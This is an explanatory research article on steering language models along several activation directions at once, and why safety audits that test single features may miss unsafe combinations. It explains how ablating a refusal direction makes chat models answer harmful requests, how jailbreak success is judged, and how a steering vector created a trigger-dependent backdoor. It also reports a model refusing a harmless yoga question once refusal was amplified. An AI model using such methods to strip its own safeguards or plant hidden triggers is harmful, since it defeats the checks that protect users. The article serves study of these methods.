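# Steering a language model along several directions at once, and what safety audits of single features miss

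## Activations, steering vectors and features

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and producing the next word. The prompt and the trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used it to make models more honest or more flattering, and to stop them refusing dangerous requests. Many of these experiments steer along one direction at a time, but an experimenter can also steer along two or more in the same run, which is called combined steering.

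The open question is whether a combination of directions can produce unsafe behaviour that no single direction produces. If it can, an unsafe model may pass an audit that checks directions one by one, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can search for the combinations the audit missed.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each layer has two parts. An attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, transforms the list at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so the list after layer ℓ is a running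 sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in full. In slightly simplified notation:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + [Attn(2) + MLP(2)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the list of numbers that the token started with. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. An activation is also a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is written as a vector of length one. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

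This additive design makes steering easy. Every layer adds vectors to a shared sum, so an experimenter can add one more, and later layers will process it along with everything else. The experimenter needs white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change a model's activations or weights, not only its inputs and outputs.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Almost all steering comes down to two operations. Addition replaces an activation h by

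h + αv

where v is a fixed steering vector and α is a number that scales it. The steering strength is the length of what gets added, so if v has length one, the strength is simply α. Directional ablation works the other way and deletes whatever the activation holds along a direction. For a unit vector r it replaces h by

h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and sum) measures how far h extends along r. Ablation multiplies r by this number and subtracts the result from h.

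For example, in two dimensions, the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation h = (2, 1) has r·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so it extends 2 units along r and 1 unit at right angles to r.

| Operation | Result | Extent along r | Extent across r | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Add 1 × r | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Add 10 × r | (8, 9) | 12 | 1 | 12.04 |
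| Ablate r | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Addition and ablation both leave the part of an activation perpendicular to r unchanged. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount along r, while ablation removes whatever extent along r the activation already has. Here that is 2 units, but it would be 7 for an activation that extended 7 units along r, and zero for one with no extent along r. Researchers can therefore use addition to test whether more of a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation to test whether the behaviour needs that direction.

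### Where directions come from

The simplest way to find a direction uses two sets of prompts, one that shows a property and one that lacks it. The experimenter runs the model on both, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a difference-in-means direction. If the prompts with the property average (4, 3) and those without it average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction r of the example. The experimenter hopes that everything the two sets share, such as grammar and the chat format, cancels in the subtraction.

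Subtracting one average from the other doesn't always cancel everything unrelated to the concept. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built steering vectors this way from 38 datasets in six models and measured how steadily each model's preference for the target answer rose as they steered more strongly. The vectors worked much better for some concepts than for others, and the ratio of the distance between the two averages to the scatter within each set was a good predictor of how well they worked (a correlation of 0.76). In artificial data with a known planted direction, the same ratio closely tracked how well the method recovered that direction. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that when a steering vector does nothing, the method may have missed the direction.

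The other common source of directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a very large dictionary. For an activation h it produces

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f says how much of that direction is present. Training rewards the network for reproducing h accurately and penalises it for using large coefficients, and the penalty drives nearly all of them to zero. Each item in the dictionary is a feature. Nobody tells the network which features to find, so labels come afterwards: people, or more often other language models, look at the passages where a feature is most active and describe what those passages have in common.

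Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at scale for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Holding a feature at a chosen value is a form of addition in which the amount added depends on how far the feature is from that value in each activation.

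The dictionary in that work was incomplete. Its reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but the researchers thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model. They also found that interesting effects usually required pushing a feature beyond any value it took on ordinary text. They guessed that this was because they changed one feature at a time, whereas a feature normally tends to be active together with several related ones. If so, testing features singly puts the model in a rather unnatural state.

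### How hard a model can be pushed

Pushing harder can strengthen a weak steering effect, but too strong a push makes the text incoherent. Templeton and colleagues report that when they set a feature to around a hundred times its natural maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

The third row of the table gives a rough idea of why. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each part of a layer uses it, so the relative sizes of its components matter. The extent across r is 45% of the total length in the unsteered activation, but only 8% after adding 10 × r. Everything else the model had computed about the token is still there, but it now makes up a small share of the activation. Later layers therefore receive activations unlike any in training, which is the explanation that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors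 in Language Models* (2026) offers for incoherent output.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, adding even a small steering vector almost surely yields activations that no prompt could have produced. Users may therefore be unable to prompt a model into a behaviour that appears under steering.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved how steering strength changes token probabilities in a simplified model, then checked the predictions on eleven real models. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls, and tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens that belong to it. This leaves a "sweet spot" where steering already favours the target concept but the probabilities have not yet collapsed onto a handful of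 tokens. Steering more strongly than this gains little. In the experiments of *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the effect of steering levelled off as strength increased, while the text became much less fluent and much more repetitive.

How much steering reduces coherence depends heavily on the behaviour and the tuning. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of many behaviours, reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour instead. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues kept coherence much higher by looking for settings that preserved at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence. In Llama-3.3-70B, they restored much of the honesty that a malicious instruction had suppressed, with coherence scores of 87 to 89 out of 100.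 However, adding a fixed vector still led to a lot of repetition in conversations of several turns.

Raw values of α are hard to compare between papers, because steering vectors differ in length and activations differ in size from layer to layer. Within one layer, though, activation lengths vary little from input to input, as *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) shows for four models, so it is meaningful to state steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation length. In the example, adding 1 × r is a push of 45%, and adding 10 × r is a push of nearly 450%. Steering along two directions at right angles, with a push of length 1 in each, gives a total push of length 1.41, so the combination may make the text incoherent even if neither push would do so alone.

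### Refusal, and how to count its failures

A refusal is a reply that declines a request. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help. The usual measure of how well that training holds up is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model is judged to have answered. The judgment may come from a person, a match against a list of phrases, or another language model.

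The choice of judge can determine whether an attack appears to succeed. Keyword matching, the method that needs the least compute, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock phrase of refusal such as "I'm sorry". A model judge is a second language model that reads the request and the reply and scores them against written instructions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied both methods to the same attacks on three open models. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time according to the model judge. They read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only repeated the request in English. The number of attempts also affects the result, because a request usually counts as answered if any attempt succeeds. They calculate that an attack that works once in a hundred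 tries has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries.

Their model judge followed a scoring rule from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a benchmark that measures whether a reply would be of any use as well as whether the model was willing to give it. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply gets marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is

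(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

so a reply that is neither specific nor convincing also scores zero. The benchmark's creators had found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated success, in part because getting past a model's safety training tends to make the model less capable.

Steering experiments especially need this kind of rule because steering often produces gibberish. Keyword matching would count a string of repeated tokens as a broken safeguard because it contains no apology, but the attacker learns nothing from it, so incoherent answers have to count as failed attacks. Without a coherence score, gibberish can also be mistaken for safe behavior. In a test of 313 harmful requests, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found low rates of harmful answers under both weak and very strong steering, but under very strong steering the output had degenerated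 into repeated markers or almost empty text. Herbster and colleagues have their judge score coherence separately for this reason, and they point to an earlier safety evaluation of steering that covered 17 datasets and never checked coherence.

### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (June 2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction for each model by taking the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Ablating this direction (removing it from the activations) made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, causing refusals on a set of 100 harmless requests. One model, for example, declined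 to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

They counted refusals by keyword and, because that method has weaknesses, had a second model check whether the replies were harmful. They also found that removing the direction did little general damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by no more than 1.5 points, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1 to 3.5 points. The intervention's success varied with the model's instructions. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B answered 4.4% of another set of requests when given its standard safety instructions and 62.9% without them.

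Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. That is a strong reading of their experiments, which did not test whether another direction could also induce refusal. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and may capture only part of that representation. Later work has revised the single-direction account, finding that refusal can depend on several directions.

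## What it means for a behaviour to be out of reach of any single vector

Suppose an experimenter adds two steering vectors, u and v, to the same activation, scaled by α and β. The result is

h + αu + βv = h + w, where w = αu + βv

Adding two vectors at the same layer and the same tokens has exactly the same effect as adding their sum as one vector. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) use this in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*; when several vectors share a layer, they sum them first and add the total once. So if such a pair makes a model do something unsafe, a single vector can make it do the same thing. The claim that no single vector reaches the behaviour is then false, unless "single" means one item from a particular list or the experimenter limits the vector's strength.

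By this standard, much of the research on combined steering is about single vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) compare four ways of combining steering vectors for writing style in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. Three of them add the sum or average of the vectors, which is itself a single vector. Only the fourth, which adds each vector at a different layer, does something that one vector might not be able to do. According to *SYNC* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues tried eight formulas for merging vectors in 2024, all of which produced a single composite vector for a single layer.

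The identity holds only if the vectors are constant. They aren't constant when an experimenter holds two SAE features at chosen values, because the amount added along each feature then depends on the activation. This makes no difference for a single activation h, because any change to h is the same as adding one vector, the new activation minus the old one. So the question of what a vector can reach is only interesting when the same vector has to work on many prompts.

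### Four senses of "out of reach"

A behaviour is out of reach of a class of interventions, on a given set of prompts, if no intervention in that class produces it on those prompts. Almost all the disagreement is about which interventions the class should include, and there are four common ways to restrict it.

1. Relative to a dictionary: the experimenter may steer only along items on a fixed list, such as the features of one SAE, and only one at a time. The sum of two items is usually not on the list.
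2. Relative to a strength limit: the experimenter may use any direction, but the added vector may not exceed a certain length.
3. Relative to the place of intervention: the experimenter may add a vector at one layer, or at certain tokens, but not at several layers in the same run.
4. Relative to the type of operation: the experimenter may, for example, add a constant vector but not ablate a direction.

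A behaviour can be out of reach in one of these senses and easy to produce in another, as some very small examples show.

### Two directions and a threshold

Let u and v be unit vectors at right angles, and let the activation h start at 0. A neuron in a later layer fires when h·u + h·v exceeds 1.5, and its firing represents the unsafe behaviour. The experimenter may add a vector of length √2, or about 1.41. Adding a vector of that length along u alone or v alone gives a sum of 1.41, so the neuron doesn't fire. Adding u + v, which also has length √2, gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the neuron fires.

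The behaviour is therefore out of reach of the list {u, v} at this strength, but the single vector u + v produces it, as does any push longer than 1.5 along u. Along the diagonal between u and v, a push only needs to be longer than 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, so the combination has an advantage only at lengths between 1.06 and 1.5. That gap grows with the number of directions. If the neuron summed the extents along 100 orthogonal directions, a push spread evenly over them would need a length of 0.15, while a push along any one of them would still need 1.5.

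If the rule instead caps each term at 1, with no limit on the total, u alone gives at most 1 and fails at every permitted strength, while u + v is allowed and gives 2. The pair does better here because it is allowed a greater total length. Limited to a total length of 1, it gives only 1.41 and fails too. An experiment that applies two vectors together, each at the strength it had alone, uses this per-term cap. The total length then depends on the angle between the vectors. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between steering vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone at one layer, and −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) Two unit vectors with the first cosine sum to a length of 1.71, and two with the second sum to 1.05.

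Both examples need the threshold. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that if everything after the intervention is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), the effects of separate features on a behaviour score add up exactly. In real models, which are not affine, the researchers always found some departure from additivity, though it was often small.

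In practice, coherence limits how strongly a model can be steered. Subbiah and colleagues, for instance, chose strengths that kept average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. Coherence is measured on the model's output, and a steering vector's length is only a rough substitute for it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies "sharp" directions, along which tiny changes to a steering vector cause large swings in behaviour that differ from input to input. These directions made up only 1–5% of the squared length of the steering vectors in that work. Two vectors of equal length can therefore disturb a model to very different degrees, so a fair comparison between a pair of vectors and a single vector has to check coherence as well as length.

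### Additions at different layers

The identity fails when the two vectors go in at different layers, because the model does something to the first before the second arrives. Write F for the computation between the two layers. Adding u before it and v after it gives

F(h + u) + v = F(h) + [v + F(h + u) − F(h)]

A single vector added after F would have to equal the expression in square brackets. If F is affine, that expression is the same for every h, so one vector is enough. Otherwise, the expression generally varies with the prompt.

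A one-dimensional example is enough to show this. Suppose a miniature layer computes F(x) = x + max(0, x), so it passes x along and adds a second copy if x is positive. Two prompts have activations −2 and 3, and we add 1 before the layer and 1 after it.

| Starting activation | No steering | Add 1 before | Add 1 before and 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

No single number, added either before or after the layer, gives the last column for both prompts. After the layer, the experimenter would have to add 2 for the first prompt and 3 for the second. Before the layer, the amounts would be 2 and 1.5.

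The layers of real models have the same property. Most current models use a gated MLP, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse for small pushes. In simplified notation the MLP computes C[φ(Ah) ⊙ Bh], where A, B and C are weight matrices, φ is a curved function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Adding a small fixed vector δ to h changes the output by approximately

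C[φ′(Ah) ⊙ Bh ⊙ Aδ + φ(Ah) ⊙ Bδ]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The vector δ is the same for every prompt, but the numbers that multiply it come from h, so the change that reaches the next layer is different for each prompt.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in two models, one vector at one layer in each run, and tracked the shift each vector caused in later layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shift was still almost uniform one layer later, with an average cosine of at least 0.8 to the mean shift. It became less uniform in deeper layers, though the cosine never fell below 0.3. The shifts were also nearly at right angles to the vectors trained at those later layers, so an early vector doesn't simply turn into the later one. Whether steering needed more than one layer depended on how the models chose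 tokens. No single-layer vector matched a set of vectors trained together at all layers when the models sampled from the predicted probabilities, but several did when the models always chose the most probable token.

A stronger vector at one layer can also partly replace edits at several layers. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with scrambled examples of a simple task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and tried to restore correct performance by editing activations. As a reference, they copied in the activations from an unscrambled prompt at one layer and all later ones. Copying the activation at one layer alone achieved less than 2% of the reference effect. A single steering vector at the same layer achieved 54% in one model and 82% in the other, but the vectors had to be 77 and 26 times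 as long, respectively, as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. At natural size, the vector did almost nothing. Whether the behaviour looks out of reach of a single layer therefore depends largely on how strong the vector is allowed to be.

It is less clear that separating vectors by layer helps in practice. Kang and colleagues found that they could steer two attributes at once, such as output language and brevity, by adding each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. They contrast this with van der Weij and colleagues, who mostly failed when they summed vectors into one. But the two projects steered for different things. Subbiah and colleagues compared separate-layer steering with three ways of merging vectors, and the traits weakened under all four methods as they added more vectors.

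Producing a behaviour also usually requires less than matching activations. In the miniature example, if the behaviour is "the final number is at least 0", adding 2 before the layer produces it for both prompts.

### Ablating several directions

Ablation removes a different amount from each activation, so a constant shift can't reproduce it in general. Suppose the activations for two prompts have components (3, 1) and (1, 3) along the orthogonal directions u and v, and we want to bring both to (0, 0). Ablating both u and v does this, but no constant shift can, because the first activation needs a shift of (−3, −1) and the second needs (−1, −3). Ablating a single direction also fails, because it brings an activation to zero only if the activation lies entirely along that direction, and these two point in different directions. For instance, ablating the diagonal direction (1, 1) leaves (1,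 −1) and (−1, 1).

The conclusion depends on requiring extents of exactly zero. If later layers respond only to whether either extent is above 0.5, a constant shift of −2.5 along each direction is enough for both prompts, but it leaves negative extents, which later layers may treat as the opposite property. Combining two operations can reach exactly zero. Ablating the direction of u − v moves both prompts to (2, 2), and a constant shift of (−2, −2) then moves them to (0, 0).

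Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, combine the two operations along one direction. For a unit vector r, they replace h by

h − r(r·h) + cr

which deletes the existing extent along r and sets it to a chosen value c. They argue that zero is often the wrong value, because typical activations lie far from zero and a behaviour's ordinary level is rarely "none". In one model with an unusual recurrent design, plain ablation produced gibberish, while setting the extent to its average on a suitable set of prompts produced coherent text. In Llama 3 8B their method also made the chance of refusal depend much less on the prompt than addition did. Here the direction stayed the same and the operation decided what it could achieve.

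Directions that are not at right angles add another complication. Take r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). Removing the span of r₁ and r₂, meaning every vector that a mixture of them can produce, leaves nothing of h in this two-dimensional example, though in a real model thousands of other dimensions would remain. Ablating r₁ and r₂ one after the other instead leaves a nonzero vector.

| Operation | Result | Extent along r₁ | Extent along r₂ |
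|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate r₁, then r₂ | (−0.48, 0.36) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Ablate r₂, then r₁ | (0, −0.6) | 0 | −0.48 |
| Subtract both original extents at once | (−1.2, −0.6) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Remove the whole span | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Ablating r₂ after r₁ puts back some of r₁, because r₂ points partly along r₁. Subtracting the original components along both directions at once removes the shared part twice. Alternating the two ablations, however, converges to removing the whole span, by the von Neumann–Halperin theorem, which *Projector-based efficient estimation of force constants* (2024) applies to a problem in physics. In this example, each further ablation leaves 60% of the length still in the span.

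A cleaner solution is to choose orthogonal directions from the start. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) worked with word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent single words. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a word's gender association, ablated the direction it relied on, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. Because the earlier directions are already gone from the data, each new one is orthogonal to them, so ablating them in turn is the same as removing their span. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ablating one direction was not enough to remove the gender information that a linear classifier can use, but ablating many was. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

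Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, say it is common to ablate a direction at every layer but subtract a vector at only one. If ablation then succeeds and subtraction fails, the reason may be the difference in layers rather than the operation.

### A fixed vector with a conditional effect

The ablation example is not enough to establish a general rule, but it might suggest that a behaviour which appears only on some inputs needs more than a constant shift. Such a shift changes every activation in the same way, so the behaviour would seem to need something else, perhaps one direction to recognise the input and another to act on it.

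Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a single steering vector can make a model's behaviour depend on a trigger in the prompt. In their backdoor task, Gemma 3 12B had to choose the riskier of two options if the trigger was present and the safer one if it wasn't. They trained one vector and added it to the last token before the answer, with or without the trigger. On new examples of the same kind, the steered model made the right choice almost every time.

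Their proposed explanation involves attention. To decide how much information to take from an earlier token j, an attention head computes the dot product of a query q from the current token and a key kⱼ from the earlier one. If steering changes the query by δ, the score becomes

(q + δ)·kⱼ = q·kⱼ + δ·kⱼ

Even if δ is the same for every prompt, the keys differ between prompts. A trigger token whose key lines up with δ gets a much higher score, so the last token takes in more information from it, and that information may push the model towards risk. In a prompt without the trigger, no key lines up with δ and little happens. Wang and colleagues tested this by restoring the last token's original queries at every layer while keeping the steering vector in place, and the backdoor stopped working. They call the evidence preliminary. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes a related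 effect in steering for refusal. It splits a steering vector's direct effect on an attention head's output into a part that is the same for every input and a scaling that depends on the input.

Training on this task is also meant to leave a model able to report that it has a backdoor. On this harder test, the steered model did worse than the original, but fine-tuning the weights failed in the same way. The conditional choices alone refute the general rule. Even a simple threshold can make a constant vector's effect conditional. If a trigger contributes 1 to a neuron that fires above 1.5, adding a constant 1 makes the neuron fire only when the trigger is present.

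The ablation and layer examples prove that no single vector can reproduce certain *activations* at the point where the experimenter intervenes. A single vector might still produce the resulting behaviour, because later layers can turn a constant shift into a conditional effect. Testing whether a behaviour is out of reach therefore requires searching for a single vector that produces it.

### Claims that experiments can test

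A claim that no single vector produces a behaviour has to specify the prompts, the rule for judging replies (including their coherence), and a limit on total steering strength that applies equally to single and combined vectors. Once those are fixed, the claim can mean any of the following.

1. No item in a given dictionary produces the behaviour at any strength within the limit, but a sum of several items within the same limit does. Because the dictionary is finite, an experimenter can test every item over a range of strengths. The result says nothing about vectors outside the dictionary, and the successful sum is one of them.
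2. The shortest sum of items that produces the behaviour is shorter than the shortest effective push along any one item. This compares two measured lengths, which were 1.06 and 1.5 in the threshold example. It matters most if the model becomes incoherent somewhere between the two. Without a dictionary there is nothing to compare, since any sum added in one place is itself a single vector.
3. Additions at several layers produce a behaviour that no addition at one layer produces. One successful vector refutes this, but no finite search can prove it. Failure is more persuasive if the experimenter trained vectors for the purpose, as Sinii and colleagues did, than if they tried only a few averages.
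4. Removing the span of several directions produces a behaviour that neither ablating one direction nor adding one constant vector produces. Beating the best single ablation supports only half of this claim. After the backdoor result, the constant vectors in the comparison should include ones trained to produce the behaviour, and the experimenter should apply all the operations at the same layers.

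## Whether the effects of separate directions add up

Each of these claims compares a combination with its parts, so it matters how separate effects combine. The simplest test takes four measurements of the same behaviour: one with neither direction, one with each direction alone, and one with both. Call the results y₀, y_A, y_B and y_AB. If the effects add, the joint result equals y₀ plus the change due to A plus the change due to B. The interaction is the part that this sum misses:

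I = y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀

Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests when unsteered, 12% when steered along either direction alone, and 48% when steered along both. If the two effects added up, the model would answer 22% when steered along both, so the interaction is 26 percentage points.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. A probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), and each direction in the example raises the log-odds by 1.90, from −3.89 to −1.99. Two such increases give −0.09, a probability of 47.7%. The effects therefore add almost perfectly on the log-odds scale. Two directions can produce far more harmful answers together than their separate percentages suggest, even if no special mechanism links them.

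Preserved effects are also easy to mistake for additive ones. *PERSONA* (2026) combines a vector for inventiveness with one for nervousness. The steered model scored 87.9 for inventiveness and 44.8 for nervousness, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when each vector acted alone. Both effects were preserved, but whether they add also depends on the unsteered scores and on how far each vector moves the other trait. *PERSONA* reports that these side effects were less than 20% of the main ones and also added up.

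### First-order and pairwise models

With more than two directions, researchers fit a model to many combinations. Let sᵢ be 1 if direction i is in use and 0 if it isn't. A first-order model gives each direction one fixed effect:

y ≈ θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + …

A pairwise model adds a term θᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ for every pair of directions, which contributes only when both are in use. With two directions, θ₁₂ equals the interaction I. With 16 directions there are 65,536 combinations, while the first-order model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137. The pairwise model leaves out any effect that needs three or more directions at once.

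The effects of SAE features on behaviour don't necessarily add up, even though an SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together. The remaining layers are not affine, so they can amplify or block one feature's effect when another is present.

Ma and colleagues measure the departure from additivity with what they call the SAE additivity residual. They sample combinations of features, record the response to each, and find the first-order model that fits best. The residual is

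SAR₁ = (mean squared error of that model) / (variance of the response across combinations)

A SAR₁ of 0.05 means that individual effects explain 95% of the variance. SAR₂ is the same residual for the pairwise model. If each feature is included independently with the same probability, SAR₁ provably equals the share of the variance that comes from interactions between two or more features.

The unexplained variance can be small even when an interaction is large. With two features and all four combinations equally likely, the unexplained fraction is I²/16 divided by the total variance, where I is the interaction.

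| Response with neither, first, second, both | Interaction | Variance | SAR₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

An audit of single features would miss the effect in the last row, because neither feature does anything alone. A first-order model still explains two thirds of the variance in that case. Rare combinations are even easier to miss. If a behaviour appeared in only one of the 65,536 combinations of 16 features, a random sample of 384 combinations would have less than a 1% chance of including it. A low residual therefore shows that individual effects predict most combinations well, but it can't rule out a dangerous exception.

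### Removing active features and adding steering features

In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues used features that were already active. For each prompt they took one activation, picked the 16 features that contributed most to it, and kept or removed each contribution. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They did this for six simple behaviours, such as copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact, in each of three language models. They measured the score the language model gave to a particular next token, or the difference between two such scores. For each prompt they fitted their statistical models to 256 combinations of kept and removed contributions and tested them on another 128.

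Individual effects predicted the responses very well, with a median first-order residual between 0.015 and 0.082 in all 18 settings. The researchers also tested how well the fitted models ranked unseen combinations, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relationship. The first-order model averaged 0.978. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in every setting. Pairs also beat an equal number of randomly chosen three-feature terms, so the gain didn't come merely from having more coefficients.

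This near-additivity depends on the choice of directions. When the researchers re-expressed the same 16 contributions along randomly rotated directions that spanned the same space and had the same total, the residual was higher in all 18 settings. In Mistral-7B, for example, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 for matching verbs to subjects, though the difference was negligible for comparing numbers. Near-additivity also depends on where in the model the features are. For three behaviours tracked across layers, the residual was between 0.11 and 0.28 at the earliest layer tested and lower at the last layer tested in eight of nine cases. The rotated directions showed a similar decline, so part of the reason is that fewer layers remain to mix the effects.

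The result was very different when they added steering vectors. They took 16 published features whose activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They added different combinations of these features to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 questions.

| | Active features kept or removed | Steering features added |
|---|---|---|
| Where the features act | One layer, one token | A different layer for each feature |
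| Response | Next-token scores | Accuracy on 1,400 questions |
| First-order residual | 0.015 to 0.082 (medians) | 0.64 |
| Rank correlation, first-order | 0.978 | 0.587 |
| Rank correlation, with pairs | 0.996 | 0.779 |

The effects of individual steering features were thus poor predictors of the effect of a combination. Including pairs in the prediction greatly reduced the overall residual, to 0.39. It improved the ranking in ten of the 14 subjects and made it worse in the other four. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, for example, but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law.

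The measured residual includes fitting error as well as real interactions, because the researchers estimated the coefficients from a limited sample. For p coefficients and n fitted combinations, the fitting error is roughly p/(n − p) of the true residual. With 512 fitted combinations, that is about 3% for the first-order model and 37% for the pairwise one. So most of the first-order residual of 0.64 probably comes from real interactions, while the pairwise residual of 0.39 may overstate what pairs leave unexplained. Neither number is precise, and a smaller run with the same 16 features gave a first-order residual of 0.78.

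It isn't clear why the two experiments differ so much, because several things changed at once. With steering at many layers, each later vector acts on activations that earlier ones have already altered. Accuracy also has a threshold, since an answer counts only when the right option scores higher than all the others. The size of the change may matter too. When the researchers removed only half of each active feature's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings. None of the behaviours in either experiment was harmful, so the results don't directly measure how effects on refusal or deception combine.

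### Interference between named vectors

Most other experiments combine vectors that researchers built to produce named traits, then check whether each trait survives. Effects are preserved if each vector does roughly what it did alone, and they interfere if at least one gets weaker or reverses. Experiments that score only the named traits can't detect a third possible outcome, a new behaviour that neither vector produces alone.

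Early results were discouraging. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) built vectors for five traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, including wealth-seeking, agreeableness and myopia (a preference for immediate rewards). When they merged all five into one vector, only myopia still shifted substantially in the intended direction. Some effects reversed. Adding the merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration, although one of the five vectors was meant to increase that opposition. Half of their formulas averaged the vectors, leaving each with a fifth of its strength, which explains some of the weakness, but the reversals are harder to explain.

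Adding each vector at its own layer worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking then shifted about as much as when each vector was used alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration shifted less, and did so less reliably. The researchers had expected interactions between layers to cause more problems than they did.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested pairs more systematically. They took 19 trait vectors for Qwen3-8B and tested all 171 pairs, adding both vectors at one layer. They label a pair constructive if both traits score at least 50 out of 100 and neither falls more than 20 points below its score under its own vector, so the traits don't have to reinforce each other. A pair is dominant if only one trait falls by more than 20 points, and destructive if both do. They counted 64 constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive pairs, so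 at least one trait lost more than 20 points in 107 of the 171 pairs.

All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model did not show strongly without steering. This is partly to be expected, because a trait that the model already shows by default doesn't rely on its vector. Zeng and colleagues also applied each vector at full strength, so many of the pairs pushed the model harder than either vector alone, and they did not test random vectors of the same length for comparison. Some of the apparent interference between traits may therefore be damage that any steering of that strength would cause.

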